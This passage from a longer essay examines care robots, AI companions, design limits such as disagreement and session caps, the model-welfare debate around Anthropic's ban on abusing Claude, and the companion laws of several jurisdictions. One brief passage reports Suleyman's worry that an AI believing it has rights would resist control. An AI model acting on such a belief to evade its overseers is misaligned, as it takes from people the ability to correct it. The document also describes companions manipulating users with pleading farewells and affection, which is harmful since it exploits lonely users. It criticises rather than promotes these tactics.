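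These effects are surprisingly large. Only about a third of homes reported a retention problem, so a 26-point drop would eliminate most of these problems. Without the subsidy method, the difference in retention was under two points and the difference in the number of care workers was about 4%. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes in areas where hiring is hard are more likely to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the larger estimates also depend on robot subsidies affecting staffing only through robots. A prefecture that subsidized robots may have helped its care homes in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for subsidies to recruit workers or improve buildings.

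The study also provides little evidence about companionship. The most common robots were monitoring systems, which detect when someone has fallen or left their bed. These were in 15% of homes, compared with 8% for lifting aids and only 3% for communication robots. The study's results and Wright's can therefore both be right, because a sensor may make the job easier by saving night workers repeated trips down the corridor, even if a talking humanoid makes it harder.

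Easing care workers' strain doesn't necessarily mean they spend more time with residents. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government survey in which 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots felt less mental strain, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits help residents who were being woken by needless checks, but those who liked a short chat at night lose that contact. The same team's later research associated robots with fewer pressure sores and less use of restraints, which suggests that the quality of care didn't suffer, although homes that bought robots may have been better in other ways.

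The most detailed recent account of a talking robot is more favorable than Wright's. *Healthcare professionals' experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care* (Zuurbier and Smaling, 2025) is based on interviews with seven people at two Dutch care organizations, one for people with dementia and one for people with intellectual disabilities. SARA shows videos, plays music and runs quizzes and exercises. Some staff said it saved them time and energy once they were used to it, and all thought it could do so in future. They also enjoyed their jobs more. Physiotherapists had asked for daily exercises that nobody had time to lead, and SARA could play a video of them.

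SARA also created work for staff, who complained about how long it took to program material for each resident. Seven interviews can't show how much time a robot saves overall. The researchers found one of the two organizations through SARA's supplier, and several interviewees were managers or innovation specialists, who may have been keener on the robot than the colleagues who avoided it.

### Who keeps the pleasant part of the work

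A machine that saves time could still make a carer's job worse if it takes over the conversation and leaves the carer with the lifting. One of the Dutch interviewees described something close to this. A resident used to complain a lot during her morning wash, so staff made her a program of her favorite songs, and she sang along with SARA while they washed her.

This was probably an improvement for the resident, and the staff were pleased. But if every wash went this way, the carer would spend her mornings handling people whose attention was on a screen. At Sakura, by contrast, staff talked with residents while brushing their teeth or lifting them, and Wright thinks this is how they built relationships with them. High-touch and high-talk care often happen together, so a machine can't take over the talking without changing the rest of the job.

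Hester would rather have machines do the heavy or tedious work so that carers have time to talk. Her example is Buurtzorg, a Dutch organization of self-managing nursing teams. The nurses use software for their records, but they wash hair, dress wounds and stay for a cup of tea. Whether they have time for this depends at least as much on how Buurtzorg organizes the work as on the technology.

Many carers say they want a similar division. Nurses in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* hoped that robots would lift heavy patients and fetch water. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff were warier of using robots for feeding, bathing, companionship and emotional support. But these nurses were imagining robots, whereas the staff at Sakura, who had used one, turned down the lifting machine. Staff in *The expected benefits of using social robots*,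 a nursing-home study, even looked forward to a social robot because they expected it to reduce their workload and improve residents' lives. Carers disagree about which tasks robots should do, and some change their minds after trying one.

Few nursing homes in the Japanese survey had communication robots, so it offers little evidence that machines are generally replacing staff in conversations with residents. The risk may be greater for people living at home, because ElliQ can talk to a client all day, while the aide comes for an hour to do the bathing.

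Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. Wright argues that if robots reduce care to simple physical tasks and use up a fixed care budget, employers will pay workers less. He suggests that Japan could end up with larger care homes staffed by migrants who speak little Japanese and leave conversation with residents to robots. When workers at Sakura learned what the robots cost, they asked why the money couldn't go into their wages.

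Eggleston and colleagues' results support only part of this prediction. Homes with robots paid about the same wages as homes without them. They were more likely to employ foreign workers, but the subsidy method showed no sign that robots were the cause. However, all the extra staff were on part-time or other flexible contracts with fewer benefits. The researchers suggest that such contracts can suit nurses who want less stress and more time at home. The work can also be insecure. The survey didn't record hours, so it is unclear whether the homes provided more care in total or divided the same hours among more people.

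### Comparison with something that never tires

A carer may also look worse next to a machine. ElliQ can listen to the same story many times without showing impatience, and a daughter who watches this may wonder why the aide seems short-tempered. *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) mentions the concern that household AI could devalue human contact if it is better than people at feigning empathy. The experiments on dehumanization lend this concern some support, but none of them involved people receiving care.

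Direct evidence is scarce. One of the Dutch interviewees worried that some residents with intellectual disabilities might grow so attached to SARA that they responded less to staff. The woman at Sakura wouldn't eat without PARO, which shows that a person may come to accept care only when a machine is present, but not that she thought less of her carers. AJC reports that Jinho Choi, a computer scientist at Emory University, found that patients enjoyed talking to bots more than to clinicians, partly because doctors never had enough time to listen. Patients might have enjoyed talking to doctors more if each appointment had lasted an hour.

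Another Dutch interviewee described a resident who refused to exercise with the robot SARA and told staff that if they wanted something, they should come themselves and earn their money. Staff at the dementia organization sometimes asked relatives to record a video or a story for the robot. One interviewee thought relatives mostly responded well to being asked, because they could see staff looking for new ways to comfort their family. These accounts suggest that families see a machine differently when a carer brings it than when it replaces a carer, but they come from staff, who may not hear less flattering remarks.

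### Better than no company

The best argument for care machines is that some people would otherwise be alone. Fortune interviewed a New York widow named Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she could have got through the months of grief without ElliQ. She said she had become very depressed, but with ElliQ there, "I have somebody to talk to." When she fell, ElliQ heard her call and phoned a neighbor and then her daughter, who lived in another state.

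It would be hard to tell Elicati to wait for a better-staffed care system. A device that talks at three in the morning doesn't replace a visitor, because nobody visits at that hour. Intuition Robotics' chief executive, Dor Skuler, says the company also wants ElliQ to nudge people toward family and the outside world. If it does, it could add to human company as well as fill in for it, though Skuler is describing an aim rather than a measured result.

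PARO's trial gives the argument modest support. Residents showed a little more pleasure and a little less agitation with the seal than under usual care. But the plush toy also made them less blank-faced, so something much cheaper may also improve somewhat on usual care. A fair test of an expensive machine would compare it with whatever else the same money could buy, such as a toy, a weekly phone call or an extra hour with an aide.

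The argument also takes the absence of company as given, though it often results from decisions about staffing and pay. Wright puts Japan's spending on care robots at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and his main objection is that it distracts governments from those decisions. Official projections put Japan's shortage of care workers at 570,000 by 2040, so higher pay alone may not attract enough people, and a country could need more machines as well.

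A talking device can fill some of a client's empty hours if an aide still visits as often as before. But if the agency shortens the visits because the client now has company, the device has replaced a person and should be compared with that person. New York's published figures on ElliQ cover loneliness and use, but not whether clients' hours of human care went up or down.

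## Whether companions should set limits

A companion sets a limit when it refuses to do something its user wants, such as put up with insults, agree with a false belief or talk until three in the morning. Unlike a servant or carer, a companion has limits only if a company designs them.

### The argument from learning

One argument for limits concerns what users learn. It resembles an argument of Immanuel Kant's, who thought that people owe nothing directly to animals, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people too. Applied to companions, it has four premises:

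1. People learn how to treat others partly from their relationships, and a relationship with a companion can be one of these.
2. A companion without limits teaches its user that other people's needs don't count.
3. Its designers can foresee this.
4. Designers who foresee such a lesson should avoid teaching it if they can do so at a reasonable cost.

People evidently carry over some of what they learn with machines to their dealings with other people, but not all of it. Some of the young adults whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said a chatbot had taught them to speak up when they were upset. But children who learned to say "bungo" to a slow-talking device rarely said it to a stranger. Nobody has shown whether contempt for a machine carries over to people.

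It is less clear that a companion teaches disregard for other people's needs. Beatrice Webb got her sense of superior power in a house full of people who had to obey despite their own needs. A user who talks to a companion at three in the morning isn't keeping anyone else awake, and he would be right to conclude that the companion doesn't need rest.

The premise is more plausible when the companion claims to live a human life. Suppose a character called Mia mentions a double shift at the hospital, then listens all night without complaint. To her user, she looks like a tired person whose tiredness never matters, which is closer to what Webb saw. A companion that is open about being a program doesn't set this example.

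A companion might also teach its user that he deserves special treatment. Muldoon and Parke warn that excessive flattery can increase narcissism and make people worse at getting on with others. They cite research on children by the psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, which linked narcissism to parents who overvalued their child and healthy self-esteem to parents' warmth. Nobody has tested whether adults respond to companions in the same way, but if they do, designers should limit flattery rather than affection.

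Some users may miss out on practice at supporting others, like the woman who found it hard to comfort people after dating a chatbot. A designer could give the companion troubles of its own so that users practice comforting it. But Chen and Hiniker list asking for care among the ways companions foster co-dependency, so this change could make the companion harder to leave.

Designers can foresee some harms better than others. They can expect a pleading goodbye to delay users, because researchers have measured this effect. Dating apps also provide a precedent. Chen and Hiniker describe deceptive notifications telling users that someone liked them, which brought people back or sold subscriptions. Match Group, a dating company that used this practice, is now under a permanent order from the US Federal Trade Commission that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. A company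 whose companion sends "I miss you" can expect the message to affect users in much the same way as those notifications. The company can also see a risk that a user will become ruder to his nanny, but it can't yet predict that this will happen.

The argument from learning supports some limits much better than others, because an uncertain risk more easily justifies precautions that do little harm. A companion that objects to insults does no harm to a courteous user, while one that stops talking at eleven may deprive a widow of her only conversation of the night.

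### Autonomy, comfort and the missing worker

An adult may reply that what he says to software in private is his own business. Xin (2026) compares American and Chinese rules on artificial intimacy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and finds this view behind the laws of New York and California. In Xin's account, those laws let users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI, leave them to bear the consequences, and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide. The draft of China's rules treated users as vulnerable and sought to protect their relationships with other people.

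Autonomy is a good reason to oppose limits that an adult can't turn off, but a poor reason to let a companion plead with someone who has already decided to leave, because the pleading works against that person's choice. Limits that users set for themselves also respect autonomy. The man who comes home in a foul mood could tell his companion at noon to stop talking at midnight. A company could also turn limits on by default and let adults turn them off, although the people who most enjoy insulting a companion would probably be the first to do so.

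Autonomy doesn't give anyone a right to mistreat a nanny. But this answer works only if devoted companions make mistreatment more likely, and experiments so far haven't shown that they do.

Isolated people have a different objection, that limits take away comfort. Elicati, the New York widow whose ElliQ kept her company through her grief, might have been worse off with a device that shut down at night. Muldoon and Parke accept that companions can comfort lonely people, but object that companies sell a private remedy for a problem that cuts to public services helped create. They may be right about the cause, but a widow who gives up her device still won't have those services.

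Her objection applies mainly to limits on availability. A companion can refuse abuse and still answer at three in the morning. Disagreement may make a companion somewhat less comforting, since people tend to feel better understood by a chatbot that agrees with them.

Companion AI also differs from domestic service in that there may be no worker to harm. As far as anyone knows, a companion has no grief to hide, as Miss Gwyn did, and doesn't need the retirement savings that Ethel Phillips lacked. Much of what was wrong with devotion in service is therefore absent, so the case for limits has to depend on harm to users and the people around them.

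It may be bad to enjoy humiliating a character, even if it harms nobody. But the fault would be the user's, and the same criticism would apply to a player who enjoyed such a scene in a video game. It doesn't obviously give a company a duty to prevent the behavior.

### Willing servants

The objection about the missing worker assumes that the companion can't be wronged. Philosophers and computer scientists were debating artificial servants before companion apps became common, and their positions lead to different conclusions about how a companion should talk to its user.

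The computer scientist Joanna Bryson holds that people should understand robots as tools. In her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves", she argued that people own robots, decide what they do and owe them nothing. She worried that people might waste time and sympathy on a machine or let its maker avoid responsibility for what it does. She later regretted using the word "slaves" because of the history of human slavery.

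On Bryson's view, a companion can be available at all hours and have no needs that compete with the user's, because it is a tool. But it shouldn't tell the user it missed them, or profess affection or loyalty in other ways that make it seem like someone to whom the user owes something.

The philosopher Steve Petersen considers robots that are persons and want to serve, such as one built to enjoy doing laundry. He argues that making this robot do laundry would not be like enslaving a human, because the robot would be doing what it most wanted to do. He adds that humans didn't choose their basic desires either.

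If Petersen is right, a companion that really wanted to keep someone company could say so honestly, and its maker would not necessarily have wronged it. But nobody has established that any current companion wants anything, so his argument can't justify the declarations of love that companions make today. His argument also concerns fairness to the servant, which could be content even as the person it serves becomes lazier or more demanding.

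Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, also philosophers, object to designing AI to be a cheerful servant. They discuss a scene by the novelist Douglas Adams in which a cow, bred to want to be eaten, recommends parts of itself to diners. They think the cow's enthusiasm doesn't make the arrangement acceptable. They argue that if an AI's interests matter morally as much as a person's, its designers should give it enough self-respect to value those interests and enough freedom to question the goals they gave it.

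Petersen could reply that self-respect is compatible with service, as it is for a devoted nurse. The disagreement is about whether a desire counts as someone's own if another person installed it to benefit themselves. Human desires evolved without any such purpose, which weakens Petersen's comparison. But parents sometimes shape their children's desires for the parents' benefit, and those desires can still become the children's own.

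Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose that an AI's appearance and manner should prompt feelings that suit its real moral status. A machine without moral status shouldn't make its user feel guilty about switching it off, and one with moral status shouldn't seem disposable. This counts against scripting a companion's devotion, because its designers have made it servile if it has humanlike moral status, and its pleas mislead the user if it has none. Where the status is unclear, they would prefer that companies not build the system, but that rule is hard to follow when experts disagree about what would settle the question.

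### Anthropic's ban and Suleyman's objection

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, is uncertain whether its models have moral status but has adopted a rule against abusing them. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the rule in October, and it took effect on November 12. The rule prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). It applies only when someone is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing remain allowed, so the man who insulted his companion twice at half past one would not have broken the rule.

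Claude mainly enforces the rule by ending the conversation. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. Anthropic first gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in August 2025, as exploratory work on model welfare. According to Goa, the models were to use it only as a last resort, after refusing and trying to redirect the user several times, and not when someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others. The user could start another chat immediately.

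Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects to the whole idea of protecting a model's welfare. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published three weeks before the ban, makes three criticisms of Anthropic's approach:

- It is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, so Claude's own uncertainty about the matter is no evidence.
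- It gives Claude humanlike traits, which make the model seem to have a self that needs protecting.
- Consciousness probably depends on biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive and stable, and language models don't.

Suleyman also argues that a capable AI that believes it has rights would be much harder to control. When asked on a podcast after the ban whether Microsoft would do anything similar, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" because telling a model in training that its feelings and needs matter would make it extremely difficult to control.

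The point about circularity is good, and it applies to companions too. A character instructed to be hurt by insults provides no evidence of hurt when it objects to one. But a model's denials are equally worthless as evidence if its developer trained it to deny having feelings. Poor evidence for consciousness isn't evidence against it. Suleyman accepts that the science is unsettled, although he states flatly that AIs are not conscious.

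His argument about control concerns what developers teach a model about itself. It is weaker against a rule about how users behave, because a company could end abusive conversations without telling the model that it has feelings. The company might do this out of concern for the user's habits, or because it doesn't want to provide a target for cruelty.

When a companion sets a limit, the wording matters. "You're hurting me" is a claim nobody can support, and it may leave the user feeling guilty. "I don't continue conversations like this" sets the same limit without that claim. Bryson and Suleyman would have less reason to object to it, and it would still let a companion with real interests leave the conversation.

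### Designs that set limits

Researchers have tested some possible limits, but mostly in chatbots that didn't express love for users. No trial has compared all of these limits in one companion.

**Disagreement** is the limit with the best evidence. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, a neutral chatbot compared well with an agreeable one, so a companion may not need to argue, only to stop agreeing automatically. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that it can stay affectionate while doing this, since a reply's warmth didn't significantly affect people's willingness to make up after a quarrel. But users tend to prefer agreement, so a company that adds disagreement could lose customers to one that doesn't.

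There is hardly any public evidence on what happens when a companion objects to abuse or ends the conversation. Goa reports that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations, and there appears to be no study of whether people behave better afterward. Users may resist an objection that sounds like a moral judgment, as they sometimes have with voice assistants. A companion could also cut off someone who is lashing out in a crisis, so Anthropic's exception for people at risk is important.

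**Referring users to people** could be as simple as asking whether they have told a friend. In the experiment on loneliness, texting another student helped more than a chatbot did, so a companion has a good reason to send students toward other people. But the researchers arranged that contact, and a chatbot's suggestion may be much easier to ignore. The suggestion could also hurt a housebound person with nobody to call, unless it came with a phone number for a visiting service.

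Muldoon and Parke compare companion apps with gambling machines, whose designers remove pauses so that players keep going. Session limits put pauses back, but their effect depends on what happens next. For example, a message cap that users can pay to lift is a sales tool. Giving up AI for two weeks slightly reduced loneliness among people who mostly used ChatGPT for work, but nobody appears to have randomly assigned companion users to a nightly cutoff.

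The limit lawmakers have most often chosen is a plain reminder that the companion isn't human. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people can know they are talking to an AI and still start treating it like a human being. He argues that a reminder interrupts their growing emotional attachment.

Bores describes the problem well, but his description also gives a reason to doubt that reminders will solve it. Muldoon and Parke use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what someone believes. A person on a glass walkway may believe it is safe and still feel afraid. A reminder that a companion is an AI corrects a mistaken belief, but most users already know it is one. The woman whose companion threatened suicide knew it wasn't a person, and the threat frightened her anyway. In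 De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people also felt less lonely after talking with a companion they knew was an AI.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and communication technology, have warned that reminders that a chatbot is not human could distress people who turn to one because they feel they have nobody else. The reminders may confirm the isolation that led these people to the chatbot. The researchers base this warning on earlier studies of attached users, not on a trial of the reminders that laws now require. Such a trial could compare a reminder shown when the app opens with one shown in the middle of an emotional conversation, and measure both attachment and distress.

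Visibly nonhuman traits can constantly remind users that a companion is not a person, without interrupting them. A companion could have a mechanical voice, look like an animal, or mention that it is talking with thousands of other people. Kim and McGill's experiment with a robot that had superhuman vision suggests that such traits could also reduce dehumanization. But they may make a companion less comforting. In De Freitas and colleagues' comparison, the formal assistant relieved loneliness much less than the caring companion, but it was both colder and more machinelike. A warm companion that is obviously a machine would be a better test.

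### What companion laws require

New York was early to regulate companions, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). California followed in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). China's rules took effect in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes them in English, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. The European Union has no law specifically for companions, but some provisions of its general AI Act of 2024 apply to them.

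| | New York | California | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice that the companion is AI** | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | If a reasonable person would take it for a human, and always for known minors | For all users, with further notices for those who show signs of dependence | Unless it is obvious |
| **Reminder about time** | None | For known minors, to take a break every three hours | For all users, after every two hours of continuous use | None |
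| **Suicide and self-harm** | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | No specific rule |
| **Flattery and dependence** | No rule | No rule | A ban on excessive catering that induces dependence and damages real relationships | A ban on manipulation that causes significant harm |
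| **Saying goodbye** | No rule | No rule | The service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation | No specific rule |
| **Minors** | No special rule | Measures against sexual images and encouragement to have sex | No virtual partners or relatives | A ban on harmful exploitation of age-related vulnerability |
| **Penalties** | Up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and orders to suspend the service | Fines that can reach a percentage of worldwide turnover |

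The New York and California laws mainly address suicide and the mistaken belief that a companion is human. They do little to restrict devotion. In either state, a companion may be available all night, forgive any insult, declare its love and beg an adult user not to leave. California's SB 243 doesn't require a companion to disclose that it is AI to an adult who plainly knows this, which probably describes most people who have installed an app sold as an AI companion.

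The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of SB 243 that would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required reminders every three hours for all users. The enacted law dropped the restrictions on rewards and encouragement and kept the three-hour reminders only for known minors.

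The laws' duties apply only to products that meet their definitions. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. The maker of a general assistant might claim that exclusion, even though Elon's companion users mostly used ChatGPT. SB 243 covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It would be harder to claim that exclusion for a general assistant that people also confide in.

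China's rules cover much more of the norm of devotion. Companies may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, and they must be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. The rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, however honest or gentle the character is. But they don't ban devotion in general, and they encourage companies to develop companions for older people.

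The ban on excessive catering is unclear. City-Yuwa's translation presents catering, dependence and damage to relationships as a sequence. If regulators have to prove all three, a companion could flatter a user without limit as long as the user's relationships weren't damaged. Latham & Watkins's English summary lists the same three elements, so it doesn't resolve the question. It also presents the two-hour reminder as a duty toward people who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's text applies it to anyone who uses the service continuously for that long.

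Time reminders that appear after two or three hours will miss many attached users. In the 28-day trial with OpenAI, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. A man who talks with his companion from 1:30 to 2:15 every night would never see a reminder, though someone who spends whole days with a companion would see several.

China's rules also require companies to announce in advance that they are closing a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't, and to let users copy and delete their chats. These duties address two of the problems users faced when companions disappeared. However, the rules did not prescribe how to withdraw a companion, and Yuan and colleagues caution that the rules may not have caused any particular company to withdraw one.

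China's largest fine for a violation under these rules is about $30,000, equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. For a large company, an order to suspend the service would be far more serious than the fine. In California, an injured user can sue without waiting for an official to act, but must show that the violation caused the injury.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It also bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behavior and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion that talks a lonely pensioner into spending her savings might fall under these bans, but one that persuades her to stay for another ten minutes probably wouldn't, because the harm would be hard to call significant.

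China's rule on goodbyes is the easiest of these provisions to test. It appears to prohibit the tactic that kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, where the companion says it has one more thing to tell them. Researchers could send the same farewells to Chinese and American apps and compare the replies. This would show whether companies follow the rule, and a separate study could then test whether users are less dependent when a companion lets them leave.
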